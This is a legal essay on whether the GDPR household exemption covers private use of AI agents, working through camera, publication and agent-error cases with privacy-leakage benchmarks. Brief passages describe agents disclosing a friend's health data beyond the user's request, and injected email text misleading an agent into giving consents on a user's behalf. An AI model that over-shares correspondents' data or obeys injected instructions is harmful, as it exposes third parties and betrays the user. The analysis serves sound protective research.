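The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, has carried the ruling in *Ryneš* over to the GDPR. Its *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020) says that a video system falls outside the exemption if it involves "the constant recording and storage of personal data" and covers a public space, even partially. The camera in *Ryneš* recorded continuously, but the judgment's passage on cameras directed outward does not mention constant recording. The EDPB's wording therefore makes the rule narrower, or at least clearer, than that passage does on its own.

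The Board gives three examples of exempt recording. A tourist films his holiday with a phone and a camcorder and shows the footage to friends and family, although a holiday film will usually include strangers in public places. A mountain biker records her descent in a remote area to watch at home, and she is exempt even if the camera captures some personal data. Someone who records a fenced garden that only the family regularly enters is also exempt, provided that the camera does not reach a public space or a neighbour's property.

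Filming the street cannot by itself explain these results, because the tourist may film more of it than Ryneš did. The tourist films occasionally, as part of a private activity, while a fixed camera records everyone who passes for as long as it runs. The EDPB's short summary *Video devices & data protection* (2026) makes the same distinction, applying the GDPR to a home camera that constantly records the street or a neighbour's property.

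The guidelines also address Butler's complaint about cameras indoors. A device that operates inside a private home "may" be exempt, so its location alone does not decide the question. The EDPB asks whether the owner has a personal relationship with the people recorded, whether the scale or frequency suggests professional activity, and how badly the surveillance could affect those people. It weighs these factors together, and none is decisive. They largely repeat the ones that regulators proposed in 2013 for people posting online, but here they apply to collection that nobody else may ever see. They are therefore the best basis for assessing an agent, which also works out of other people's sight.

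### A doorbell with long hearing

The best-known English dispute about home cameras, *Fairhurst v Woodard* (County Court at Oxford, 2021), also shows the risk of devices that collect more than their owner needs. Jon Woodard, an audio-visual technician, had a Ring doorbell with a camera and microphone at the front of his house in Thame. He had a similar camera on his shed, facing a shared car park, and put another on a neighbour's wall, overlooking a driveway. The cameras could send clips to his phone when they detected movement.

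After three men came to his parking space at night, apparently to steal his car, Woodard shared footage with a neighbours' WhatsApp group. A few days later he sent his neighbour Mary Fairhurst two pictures of her standing by the car and called this "suspicious behaviour". Fairhurst, who said the distress had driven her from her home, sued him. Preston (2021) reported in *Fairhurst v Woodard, Neighbour CCTV harassment and data protection claim succeeds* that her claims for harassment and breach of data protection law succeeded. Her claim in nuisance failed.

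Sound was a large part of the problem. *Ring Doorbell and video cameras breach neighbour's data protection rights*, a note on the case by the law firm Herrington Carmichael, reports that the judge found the devices picked up sounds from too far away. The Gazette, a regional newspaper, put the range at 40 feet (about 12 metres). A person who wants to know who is at the door has little need to hear conversations at that distance.

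Woodard does not seem to have relied on the household exemption, which the judge's summary of the two sides' positions does not mention. He defended the cameras as crime prevention, which he said was a legitimate interest, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *UK homeowner's use of Ring security camera found to infringe UK GDPR*. He would have needed that defence only if the GDPR applied to him. The judge did not believe his claim that the ICO had told him he could not register as a controller because he lived in a domestic dwelling, and she wrote that such advice would have been "patently wrong".

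*Fairhurst* is therefore weak authority on the exemption. A commentary in the Law Gazette reasoned that filming beyond the boundary would have taken the system outside the exemption, and cited the ICO's guidance that data protection law does not apply to a camera that captures only the owner's home and garden. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys points out that county court judgments do not bind other courts. The case is more useful for showing what follows once a householder is a controller. Woodard's wish to prevent crime did not justify recording all the sound his equipment could pick up, and a user who gives an agent ten years of mail to find one dinner date could face the same objection.

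### A mailbox compared with a street

Ben chose to write to Ana and decided what to tell her, whereas the people on Ryneš's footpath were only walking past. Ryneš's camera also created a record that would not otherwise have existed, while Ben's email was in Ana's mailbox before she connected an agent to it. These differences explain why the CJEU could, in the same judgment, treat correspondence as private but not the use of the camera. They explain less well why the exemption would cover data about people the sender mentions, such as Ben's therapist, though the word "incidentally" seems meant for them.

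It should not matter that the mailbox is on a company's servers rather than in Ana's house. According to Woods's (2014) analysis, the Advocate General in *Ryneš* thought that family life could extend beyond the home, to a hotel room or a family car. An email account that only Ana can open is at least as private as a hotel room.

The comparison with a camera still has some force, because an agent can run all the time, like Ryneš's camera system. If Ana sets up a task that starts whenever a message arrives, the agent processes each message without anyone first deciding to read it. But constant operation was only part of the problem in *Ryneš*. The camera also constantly gathered new information from outside, while the agent works on messages that would have arrived anyway. A mail filter runs constantly too, and it would be odd if that alone made its owner a controller. A standing task seems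 to bring Ana's position closer to Ryneš's without making the two equivalent.

An agent can also extract more from Ben's messages than Ana would by reading them, but the outward test does not capture this difference well. Nobody could watch Ryneš's pictures live, and the CJEU did not ask how much he had looked at or learned. The concern fits better under one of the Board's factors for indoor devices, the effect on the people recorded. It counts against exempting Ana, though her friendship with Ben counts in favour.

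The text also leaves Ana's home and goes to her provider, but this does not make it "directed outwards" in the sense used in *Ryneš*. That phrase described where the camera pointed, not where the recordings went. Ryneš kept his recordings on his own hard disk and still lost the exemption. Using a company's service cannot be enough to lose it, because recital 18 assumes that people will use such services for private purposes. *Jehovan todistajat* does make the destination of data relevant, but only if the purpose is to make the data accessible to an unrestricted number of people, which is far more than one provider.

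On these arguments, an agent that searches Ana's mail, summarises it and drafts her replies differs from Ryneš's camera because it handles what other people sent her. The comparison is much more convincing when the agent collects information that nobody sent her.

### Facts that bring an agent closer to *Ryneš*

Live recording of calls is the clearest example. An email is already a record, but a phone call normally leaves no record of what was said. If Ana's agent listens to her calls and writes them up, it creates a record of what Ben said, much as the camera created a record of who walked past. One recorded call with a friend, kept for her own use, resembles the tourist's film and may well be exempt. Recording every call is different because it also captures the school secretary, the plumber and strangers who have dialled the wrong number. An agent in a wearable device that listened all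 day would be closest to the camera. On a train it would record passengers who had no dealings with Ana, and it is hard to see why the law should treat its microphone more generously than a camera.

Group chats are harder to classify. Suppose Ana belongs to a chat for 300 residents of her district, most of whom she has never met. They chose to write to the group, and if she asks what she missed this week, the agent does what she could do by scrolling up. But she could also tell it to watch the chat permanently and note who is away, who is ill and who has fallen out with whom. She would then be monitoring people she has no personal relationship with, in a place where they are mostly talking to one another. The size of the group and the ease of joining it would matter, because a group that anyone in the district can join is more like a public space than a chat among four cousins is.

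Shared calendars raise a similar problem between friends. Ben might share his calendar with Ana so that she can find a free evening. He writes the entries for himself, and some may be therapy appointments. An agent that looks at the calendar once to suggest a date stays close to the purpose of sharing it, but one that checks it every hour and keeps the old entries builds up a history of his movements. In the *Ryneš* case, the Czech data protection office complained that a camera facing a neighbour's door could show when people came home and with whom. A calendar history could be more precise, although the friendship and Ben's choice to share would still count in Ana's favour.

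Ana may also tell the agent to research every new sender online and save a note on each. She would then be collecting data that the senders never gave her, and many of them will be strangers. This is closer to the preachers' notes in *Jehovan todistajat* than to reading a letter. That case does not settle the point, because Ana has no organised community behind her, but she could no longer rely on "correspondence" to cover everything the agent does. If she connects the agent to a doorbell camera that constantly records the street, *Ryneš* applies directly and puts the recording outside the exemption.

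In any of these situations a court could hold that Ana is a controller for the monitoring while leaving the rest of her mail exempt. She would then need a legal basis, and Ryneš's defence would be harder for her to use because he had suffered years of attacks and had already tried security glass, a wall and a shutter. Ana wants to save time, and she could save much of it by having the agent take notes only when she asks. Telling people would be easier, since an agent can announce at the start of a call that it is recording. The announcement would serve the same purpose as the sign that Ryneš should have put on his house.

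## Publishing other people's data online

The camera cases are about collecting data from outside the home. The CJEU applies a different test to what a person does with data afterwards. Someone who makes other people's data "accessible to an indefinite number of people" loses the household exemption, even if she has no business interest and did all the work at home.

This test could affect Ana in two ways. She might post something her agent wrote about her friends. She also sends their messages to a company whenever the agent retrieves them, and that company has staff, contractors and possibly a model to train.

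### The parish web pages

Bodil Lindqvist helped prepare people for Communion in the Swedish parish of Alseda. At the end of 1998 she set up web pages on her home computer so that parishioners preparing for Confirmation could easily find the information they needed. According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003), the pages also described Lindqvist and 18 of her colleagues in mildly humorous terms. She wrote about their work and hobbies, and in several cases gave a phone number or family circumstances. She mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot and was working part-time on medical grounds.

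Lindqvist took the pages down when she learned that some colleagues disliked them, but prosecutors still charged her. A court fined her 4,000 kronor, about €450, for processing data without notifying the regulator, processing sensitive data and transferring data abroad without authorisation. The colleagues were parish volunteers, according to the CJEU's *Lindqvist* judgment, and nobody was making money.

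She argued that the 1995 Directive was about economic activity and did not reach a volunteer's web pages. According to van de Sloot, the Swedish government and the Advocate General both accepted this, although neither thought the household exemption covered her. The CJEU rejected her argument and dealt with the household exemption in a few lines, part of which Steyn quotes in *Harrison v Cameron*. The exemption covers only activities in the course of private or family life, and the CJEU held that this is "clearly not the case" when someone publishes personal data on the internet for an indefinite number of people.

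Van de Sloot criticises the CJEU for giving no arguments for this and for using a much narrower idea of private life than the European Court of Human Rights, which counts expressing oneself in public as part of private life. The criticism is fair, but the result is easy to defend. Once the foot injury was on a public page, neither Lindqvist nor her colleague could control who learned about it, so the Commission's assumption that private processing is mostly harmless no longer held.

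The CJEU left the Swedish courts to balance the colleagues' privacy against Lindqvist's freedom of expression, and did not itself hold that the pages were illegal. It decided that loading data onto a web page was not a transfer to a country outside the EU. It also held that the remark about the foot was health data. By the same reasoning, if Ana posted that Ben had started treatment, her post would contain health data, even if she meant it kindly.

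### Tax records and a police station video

In the next case, *Satamedia* (2008), the Finnish company Markkinapörssi collected public tax records on about 1.2 million people and printed their names and approximate incomes in a newspaper, arranged by municipality. Another Finnish company, Satamedia, let customers text in a name and receive the same data about that person. The CJEU held that the household exemption did not apply because the companies' purpose was to make the data accessible to "an unrestricted number of people".

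The companies could not have relied on the household exemption anyway because they were not natural persons. The tax records were already public, but people who republished them still had to follow data protection law. The text service gave each customer only the record they asked for, but it was open to any customer, so its total audience was unlimited.

*Satamedia* also shows that a publisher outside the household exemption can still argue that its activity is journalism. The CJEU read the Directive's protection for journalism broadly, to include any activity whose sole object is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public. But the Finnish courts held that the companies' wholesale publication of the records was not journalism, and in 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found that the resulting ban did not violate their freedom of expression.

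Sergejs Buivids was closer to an ordinary internet user. He filmed himself giving a statement in a Latvian police station and put the video on YouTube. Zaballos and Negro, of the law firm Cuatrecasas, explain that the video showed officers at work and that he had not asked for their consent. The Latvian regulator found that he had broken data protection law. Buivids said he wanted to expose unlawful conduct by the police.

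*YouTube videos and data protection liabilities*, a post on the barristers' blog Panopticon, contrasts Buivids with Lindqvist. She was writing for a parish, while he was complaining about his own treatment, which sounds more personal. In *Buivids* (2019), the CJEU still refused him the household exemption because he had published the video on a site where users can send, watch and share videos, "without restricting access to that video". It left the Latvian court to decide whether he could rely on the exemption for journalism instead.

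The *Buivids* ruling made access settings part of the test. SCL's *Buivids*, a comment on the ruling, criticises this and argues that the CJEU had already gone wrong in *Ryneš*, the home camera case, by confusing the subject of processing with its purpose. But looking at the settings has some merit, because Ana can check who is able to open a post before she publishes it, and Ben can check afterwards.

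Buivids might not have qualified for the household exemption even if he had restricted access to the video. According to van de Sloot, the CJEU also relied on the fact that he gathered the data in a non-private place, as it had in *Ryneš*.

### Family photographs and friends lists

The CJEU's wording is easy to apply to a web page that anyone can open. It was not written for the audiences most people now share things with, which fall somewhere between one friend and the whole world. Van de Sloot asks whether an email to 1,000 friends, with their addresses hidden from one another, would still be exempt. On the wording of *Lindqvist* it should be, because a thousand is a large number but not an indefinite one.

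The Article 29 Working Party gave audience size more weight in its 2009 opinion on social networks. It regarded users as normally exempt while only contacts they had chosen could see their data. The exemption did not cover a profile that every member of the network could see or that search engines could index. The Working Party also thought that having many contacts, some of whom the user did not know, could indicate that the exemption did not apply. People who used a network mainly to advance commercial, political or charitable goals would also lose the exemption.

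Few regulators pursued individuals on this basis. According to van de Sloot's summary of the GDPR impact assessment, the Commission found that EU countries limited or ignored social network users' duties and concentrated on the platforms. When the legislators later added social networking to the examples in recital 18, they did not specify how many people may see a post.

Relatives have been more willing than regulators to go to court. In May 2020 the district court of Gelderland, in the Netherlands, ordered a grandmother to remove photographs of her grandchild from Facebook and Pinterest, which she had not done when the child's mother asked. The court accepted that the household exemption could in principle cover posting family photographs. But it did not apply the exemption because the grandmother had not shown how she had protected her Facebook account, it was unclear whether search engines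 could find the pictures, and other people might pass them on. She therefore needed permission from the child's legal representatives, which she did not have. The court set a penalty of €50 for each day she failed to comply, up to €1,000.

Two of these reasons follow from the CJEU's test, because anyone could see the photographs if the account was open or Google could find them. It also seems reasonable to expect the person who controls the settings to prove what they are. The last reason is too broad because it would also exclude correspondence, which can be exempt even though any recipient can forward an email or show a letter to a neighbour.

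In *On the Principle of Accountability*, a chapter on smart homes, Urquhart and Chen (2020) cite a Dutch social media ruling, apparently the grandmother's case, as a sign that family members could soon enforce data protection rights against each other. Their example is a teenager who asks his father to erase embarrassing footage from the family's camera. The grandmother's case suggests that a close relationship will not protect someone who has published a relative's data, but it is much weaker evidence about data that stay inside the family.

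### The yacht club's chats and the Barge-Gate website

The English case *Phillips v Oloffs* (2026) concerned an accusation made to both closed and open audiences. The claimant, a former Commodore (head) of the Greenwich Yacht Club, kept a Dutch barge there. The defendant, another former committee member, accused him of receiving preferential mooring rates, which an independent investigation had found to be untrue. The defendant made the accusation in emails, on posters, in a club WhatsApp group and on a Facebook feed, and set up a website called Barge-Gate. The claimant sued for harassment, breach of confidence, misuse of private information and breach of the UK GDPR.

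Mrs Justice Hill held that the exemption covered the WhatsApp and Facebook posts. *The extent of the purely personal and household carve-out*, from Information Rights and Wrongs, quotes her finding that these groups were "entirely internal to the private members of the Club". 5 Essex Chambers describes the website, Barge-Gate, as amateurish and self-funded, with a handful of visitors, but the exemption did not cover it because anyone could have read it. The judge relied on *Lindqvist*, a CJEU ruling about a parish website from 1998. CJEU rulings from before 2021 still bound the High Court, as Steyn had explained in *Harrison v Cameron*.

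Commentators differ on how firmly Hill decided whether the household exemption covered the website. 5 Essex Chambers and Information Rights and Wrongs both report that it could not. RPC's *Take 10* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports only that the claimant had a realistic prospect of proving this at trial. RPC's version fits the procedure better, because the defendant had applied for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial, and a claimant can defeat such an application by showing a real prospect of success. If RPC is right, the judge finally disposed of the claim about the chats but did not have to reach a final view on the website. Her provisional view was that pursuing the website claim alone would be an abuse of the court's process, because so little was at stake.

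5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* describes an English case about a dispute on Twitter. The defendants said that tweeting was a personal activity, and the court left that question for trial.

5 Essex Chambers concludes from the yacht club case that the medium matters as well as the content and the motive. "Audience" would be a better word than "medium", since a public Facebook page would have been as open as the website. The defendant was campaigning in the chats too, and might have lost the exemption under the Working Party's 2009 opinion. If the mere chance of onward sharing were enough to lose it, as the Dutch court suggested, the Facebook feed could have fallen outside the exemption because any member could have copied a post. Hill's approach is easier to apply and leaves people freer to argue with one another in private.

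### What the rule leaves open

The cases support the rule that anyone who posts other people's data where the public can open them is outside the exemption, whatever the motive and however few people look, while sharing with a closed group is exempt if the activity is otherwise personal. Ana can share a summary of the family's news with her cousins in their WhatsApp group, but if she posts the same summary on a public blog, she becomes a controller for it.

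The rule is harder to apply to large groups. 5 Essex Chambers says the claimant broadcast information to hundreds of people, apparently on the club's forum, so a private club can be quite big. Its members have still joined the club and have a reason to be there. But if the administrator of Ana's residents' group admits anybody who asks, a court that looked at who could get access would probably treat a post there as public.

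Suppose Ana's only followers are 30 relatives, but she has never changed the setting that lets anyone view her photographs. She is outside the exemption on the wording of *Lindqvist* and *Buivids*, even if no stranger ever looks. A locked account with 5,000 followers passes the CJEU's test, although it has the high number of contacts that worried the Working Party. A better test would be whether the account holder chose her followers and knows who they are, because a person who accepts every request has not really limited her audience.

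### Whether using an AI provider counts as publishing

When Ana's agent retrieves Ben's emails, it sends the text to her AI provider. She has not published anything on the ordinary meaning of the test, because she knows which company receives the text and its other customers cannot open her chats. Her email company already stores the same messages, and it would be strange to say that everyone with a webmail account publishes their emails.

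Even if the provider is a single company, the question is who can get the data from it. Buivids also gave his video to a single company, YouTube, which showed it to anyone who wanted to watch.

*Jehovan todistajat*, a case about notes on door-to-door visits, provides the best argument against Ana. The preachers sent their congregations the names of people who wanted no more visits, and the congregations compiled lists. The CJEU held that the preachers had thereby made some of the data accessible to "a potentially unlimited number of persons". Because a congregation is an identifiable body, the passage could mean that giving data to one organisation is enough. Van de Sloot wonders whether the CJEU was thinking that anyone might become a Jehovah's Witness and see the list, which he calls a stretch. Even if it was, Ana's provider is different, because opening an account with it doesn't give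 anyone access to her chats.

Human review complicates the answer. If Ana uses Gemini, she cannot know which of Google's reviewers might read her chats, or how many. According to van de Sloot, the Finnish text of *Satamedia* uses a word that can mean "unspecified", and these reviewers are certainly unspecified to her. But Lindqvist's pages, the Finnish newspaper and the YouTube video were open to the public, while a reviewer sees a chat only because the company has assigned it to him. The GDPR also has a separate term, "recipient", for anyone to whom data are disclosed, so disclosing data to a recipient must be something less than publishing them. A reviewer who knew Ben could still harm him, but that is a reason to limit human review rather than to call it publication.

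Similar reasoning applies to subcontractors, such as the cloud companies that run a provider's servers. The provider may use dozens of them and replace them without asking Ana, but each works for the provider and none makes the data public. Ana's position would be weaker if the terms allowed the provider to sell chats to any buyer. She would then have given Ben's messages to a company that offered them to anyone, much as Buivids did with his video.

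Model training is the hardest part because a model's answers are available to anyone who uses it. Suppose a provider trains on a chat in which the agent told Ana about Ben's depression, and a stranger later asks the model about Ben. If the model repeated the information, it would work rather like Satamedia's text service, which gave one person's details to whoever asked. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, including names and phone numbers, but they are much more likely to reproduce text that occurs many times. A stranger will seldom be able to retrieve a single remark about a private person, whereas anyone could watch the YouTube video by clicking on it.

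The CJEU's two ways of putting the test also lead to different results here. In *Jehovan todistajat* it looked at the purpose of the activity, and Ana's purpose is to arrange a dinner. In *Buivids* it asked what kind of access Mr Buivids had permitted. That question is less favourable to Ana if she has left a training setting on, since she could have turned it off.

A court would probably still not treat her as a publisher, because the provider decides whether and how to train and takes any steps to keep personal details out of the model's answers. The question should arise less often in Europe if large technology companies keep their promise to Ireland's regulator not to train on private messages.

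Ana can publish a chat herself. Some chatbots let a user create a link that opens a conversation for anyone who has it. If she sends the link to her sister, she has shared the chat with one person, though her sister could pass it on. If she posts the link on a public page, anyone can read what the agent wrote about Ben, and she is in the same position as Lindqvist.

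## Agents that send, share and decide on their own

Ana chooses to post a link to one of her chats, but her agent can send messages, publish posts and sort her mail without her checking each step. The household exemption covers only what a natural person does in the course of a private activity, so it matters whether something the agent did unprompted is still Ana's act, and whether the activity is still private after the agent makes a mistake.

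### Whose act it is

Under Article 4(7) of the GDPR, a controller is a person, a company, a public authority or some other body. An AI agent is none of these, so it can't have legal duties. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, takes this approach in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) and describes agents as a "means" of processing. In its example, an agent notices a trip in an employee's calendar, contacts hotels, buys tickets and sends the employee the plan. An office assistant or a travel agency could do the same work, so the AEPD advises organisations to start with how the law would treat the assistant or agency, and then look at what the agent changes.

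The AEPD wrote this for organisations and expressly left out the domestic use of agents, though it noted that domestic use may also have legal implications. Its comparison still helps in Ana's case. Suppose she paid a student to handle her letters. If he put one in the wrong envelope, that would be a mistake in her correspondence. If he copied Ben's letters to sell them, he would be acting for himself and would become a controller in his own right. An agent can make the same kind of mistake, but unlike the student, it cannot be responsible for what it does. When it departs from what Ana wanted, the responsibility lies with a person or a company, usually Ana, her provider or both.

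Processing should not fall outside the exemption merely because software, rather than a natural person, picks the recipient and the words, since an automatic holiday reply would then fall outside it too. But the AEPD points out that agents can also change the context and scope of processing and add purposes to it. An agent that began searching Ben's messages for a new tenant on its own initiative could therefore take Ana outside the exemption, as the same search at her request probably would.

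The Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the EU, also does not want autonomy to shift responsibility. Rijo (2026), in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*, quotes its August draft guidelines on language models, under which calling a system an agent "should neither displace nor dilute" the roles of controllers and processors. A May version, the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026), was also meant to clarify the responsibilities of end-users. But the guidelines only interpret the modernised Convention 108, which has its own household exemption, so they would not give Ana new duties in her private mail. The committee planned to adopt them at its plenary, scheduled for 17 to 19 November 2026, but by early December it was unclear whether it had done so.

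Dividing responsibility among people and companies is harder. The ICO, the UK regulator, says in its January 2026 *Tech futures* report on agents that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. It also lists the difficulty of working out who is controller and who is processor as a new risk. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) see a similar problem in the EU's AI Act. They think its assumption that lawmakers can allocate duties through clearly defined roles is a poor fit for systems that act and adapt by themselves. They also find that the Act deals inadequately with agents that move personal data between private and professional settings, as Ana's does. The Act would not fill the gap left by the household exemption anyway, because Article 2(10) frees individuals from a deployer's obligations when they use AI for purely personal,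 non-professional activity.

### A message to the wrong Marta

Ana asks her agent to send her cousin Marta the name of a restaurant that Ben recommended in the email about his depression. The agent picks the wrong Marta from the address book and forwards the whole email to a woman who works with Ben.

The agent was running Ana's errand from her account, so this counts as her act for the exemption. It is probably still a private one, since people have always misaddressed letters and one unintended reader is not an indefinite audience. Her lack of harmful intent doesn't matter, because the court in *Ryneš* set motive aside when it applied the exemption. That helps her here, because a careless result doesn't turn a private errand into something else.

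Ben would therefore probably have no claim against Ana under the GDPR, however much the email damaged him at work. He might have one under laws that protect confidences. The AEPD's comparison with a human assistant leads to the same answer. If Ana had forwarded the email herself, nobody would think she had become a controller by mistyping a name.

The result changes if the email came from her tenant and the errand was about the flat. Ana is probably a controller for those messages, and under Article 4(12) an accidental disclosure is a personal data breach. She would have to report it to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless it was unlikely to put the tenant's rights at risk. If the risk was high, she would also have to tell him, and neither duty depends on what she intended.

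Intent does matter for fines. In *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (2023), a case about a Lithuanian Covid-19 app, the CJEU held that regulators can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. They can also fine it for what a processor did on its behalf, unless the processor pursued its own purposes or acted in a way that the controller could not reasonably have agreed to. The judges had companies in mind, but their last point suggests asking whether an agent's user could reasonably have agreed to this kind of action. Ana asked the agent to send an email, so she would find it hard to argue that using the wrong address was wholly outside what she had agreed to.

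### A public post about Ben

Ana is running a race for a mental health charity and asks her agent to announce it on her page, which anyone can read. The agent searches her mail for the reason she is running and adds to the post that her friend Ben started treatment in March.

The text is clearly Ana's if she approved it, even if she only glanced at it. If she had turned off the approval step, she would have wanted a public post but not decided to publish anything about Ben's health.

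The CJEU's two versions of the publication test again lead to different answers. Ana did not mean to publicise Ben's illness, which helps her under *Jehovan todistajat*, but she had left the page open to anyone, which counts against her under *Buivids*. The *Buivids* approach seems more likely to prevail, because Ana chose a public page and gave the agent access to her mail. She would then be a controller for the post, much as Lindqvist was.

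Her case is stronger if she asked the agent to message her cousins and it posted to the public page instead. She then chose neither the content nor the audience, and could argue that she never agreed to a public post. A court might accept this for the hours before she noticed. After that, leaving the post up would be her own decision, and a court might treat her like the Dutch grandmother who didn't take down her photographs.

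Ben would mainly want the post removed, and his right to erasure under Article 17 does not depend on anyone being at fault. If he claimed compensation, Ana could escape liability under Article 82(3) only by proving that she was "not in any way responsible" for the event that harmed him. She would struggle to prove that if she had switched off the approval step herself.

According to Rijo, the Council of Europe's August draft calls for effective review by a person with real authority to pause, override or reverse an agent's action before the agent does anything with significant or irreversible effects. The draft also calls for separating permission to read data from permission to create, send or delete them. These recommendations are for organisations, but a private user could follow both, since an agent that can read Ana's mail does not also need permission to post. An approval screen helps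 only if Ana reads it. The AEPD's list of threats includes automation bias, people's tendency to trust what a machine proposes, and the shifting of all responsibility onto the user or a human supervisor. A provider should not be able to answer every complaint by saying that Ana approved the action.

Someone outside the household may also cause the mistake. An incoming email can contain text written to mislead the agent, and the AEPD warns that an agent under attack might give consents or enter into contracts on a user's behalf. If a stranger obtained Ben's messages this way, he would be acting for his own purposes and would be the obvious person to pursue. Ana would be in a similar position to someone whose email account had been hacked. The GDPR doesn't require her to protect Ben's messages against this while she is exempt, but Article 32 requires her to take appropriate security measures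 for her tenant's messages.

### The message Ana never saw

Late one evening Ben writes to Ana that he has stopped taking his medication and would like to talk. Overnight her agent ranks her mail, puts messages about a parcel and a dental appointment at the top, and archives Ben's message as needing no reply. She finds it two weeks later.

Nothing left the mailbox and nobody else read the message. This case fits the exemption most easily of those so far, because sorting mail is a household activity. Ana turned the ranking on, so the sorting counts as her own activity even if she never knew how it worked. Yet Ben may be harmed more than if his email had gone to the wrong Marta, and he will probably conclude that his friend ignored him. The exemption does not depend on how much a message matters to its sender.

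Applying the GDPR would not help him much. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them, and a friend's silence would rarely have such an effect. The AEPD stresses that automation does not always involve an automated decision in this sense. Its example is an agent that picks out events for employees and sends them summaries, which is close to what Ana's agent does each morning.

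Article 22 is more relevant to Ana as a landlord. If the tenant leaves and 40 people email about the flat, the agent might score their messages and show her only five. The GDPR probably applies because she is letting property, and the question is whether being turned down for a home is significant enough for Article 22 to apply. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement as examples. In a city with few vacancies, losing a chance at one flat can decide where a family lives, though it may seem less serious than those examples.

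Ana made the final choice of tenant, but she chose among five people, and only the agent considered the other 35. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a case about a German credit agency, the CJEU held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. If Ana read all 40 messages and used the ranking only to decide where to start, she would avoid most of this difficulty, but she would still have to tell the applicants how she uses their data.

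The ICO expects agents to lead to more automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's version of Article 22. It allows more such decisions if there are safeguards, and keeps the tighter limits mainly for special category data. A British landlord would therefore have more freedom than Ana to use a ranking, unless the applicants' emails mentioned their health or religion. The ICO planned to consult on new guidance during 2026.

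### How often agents share too much

Researchers have started to measure how often agents pass on information they should have kept private. Several of their tests draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information moves in line with the norms of the setting where someone shared it. Under this theory, Ben can properly tell Ana about his illness, but Ana can't properly tell his colleague. The household exemption doesn't make this distinction and can cover both messages as private correspondence.

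*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios in a simulated workspace with six apps, including a messenger, a calendar and a shop, but no email. Each scenario listed items the agent had to share and items it had to leave out. In one example, with no attacker involved, a user asks the agent to send a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list, and the agent includes personal purchases too.

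Twelve of the 15 agents leaked something in more than half of the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of scenarios and completed 81.2% of the tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 98.3% and completed 96.6%. An agent can therefore complete most tasks without leaking often. Refusals can also make an agent look more careful than it is. One agent leaked in only 18.8% of all scenarios, but it refused 41.9% of them and leaked in about a third of those it attempted.

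Most of the scenarios (75) used vague requests such as "summarise my list", which a careless agent answers by sharing everything. Another 24 tested whether the agent adjusted what it shared to suit the recipient. These are the closest to the forwarded email about Ben, though picking the wrong Marta is a different kind of error from telling the right one too much.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic setting, testing 12 agents on 936 tasks in 11 working copies of everyday applications, including Gmail and WhatsApp. In one task, an HR employee asks an agent built on GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent finds a background-check record and includes it, although the manager does not need it.

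The lowest leak rate was 32.5%, for Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, and the highest was 94.4%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash running in Google's agent software. The same model's leak rate could vary by more than ten percentage points depending on the software around it, so Ana cannot predict how careful her agent will be just by knowing which model it uses. Running each task five times raised the leak rates by 4 to 19 points, because an agent that held something back on one attempt sometimes disclosed it on another.

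The agents were much better at protecting information that is obviously secret. On average, they leaked credit card details in 17.1% of cases, but booking details in 76.5% and personal preferences in 84.7%. Calendars were the worst source of leaks and WhatsApp the worst destination. This puts correspondents at risk, because what friends tell each other is seldom as obviously secret as a card number. An agent might treat an entry for Ben's Thursday appointment as an ordinary booking.

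Goel and Gurevych also tried three simple safeguards, which cut the leak rate by 33 to 36 percentage points on the tasks that agents attempted. The agents also completed more tasks. Providers could therefore prevent a large share of these disclosures without making their agents less useful. But an agent that began with a leak rate above 90% would still leak in more than half of its attempts.

Office agents show the same weakness. *CI-Work* (2026), a test of agents handling workplace information, found violation rates from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. Its scenarios and scoring differ too much from those of the other two tests to compare the percentages directly.

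### From the tests to a real mailbox

Ana should not expect her agent to leak in two tasks out of three. Goel and Gurevych used an automated search that favoured scenarios in which trial agents finished the task but disclosed too much. They treat their results as a way to rank agents, not as an estimate of how often leaks happen in everyday use. Guo and colleagues had an AI model reword the instructions using patterns from known leaks, such as asking for a briefing that makes sense on its own, which can lead an agent to add background. They did not allow instructions that asked for protected information outright. The mailboxes were synthetic, and the headline figures come from tests in which no user checked each message before it was sent.

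Real use is riskier than testing in one respect, because the risk adds up over many tasks. If an agent had an independent 1% chance of disclosing something inappropriate in each task, a person who gave it 300 tasks would have about a 95% chance of at least one leak. The 1% is invented, but the example shows how a rate that looks reassuring in a test can still lead to leaks for most regular users.

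It is also difficult to decide what counts as a leak. Guo and colleagues had an AI model judge each item while playing three kinds of people, ranging from strict to relaxed about privacy. They kept an item only if all three objected to sharing it, then checked it against a written policy. This avoids counting trivial disclosures, but neither an agent nor a benchmark can reliably identify a leak between real friends, because that depends on facts the mailbox may not contain. For example, Ben may have told all his colleagues about his depression, or he may mind more about Marta learning that he has been looking for another job.

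A leak in these tests also may not break the law. Guo and colleagues matched the disclosures to legal provisions and found that agents often violated broad ones, including Articles 6 and 32 of the GDPR. If Ana's agent did the same with a friend's message while she was exempt, it would infringe neither article. The tests are better evidence of harm to correspondents than of their legal rights. They also don't cover Ben's archived message, because they measure what agents disclose, not what they hide from their own users.

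The figures could still matter in court, because they make it harder for a controller to argue that a leak was unforeseeable. A landlord who lets an agent email tenants unchecked after results like these are published looks more negligent than one who did so before. Ana could let her agent search freely and keep the approval step for anything that leaves the mailbox. This would take her a few seconds per message and would prevent many of the mistakes if she checked the recipient's name as well as the text.

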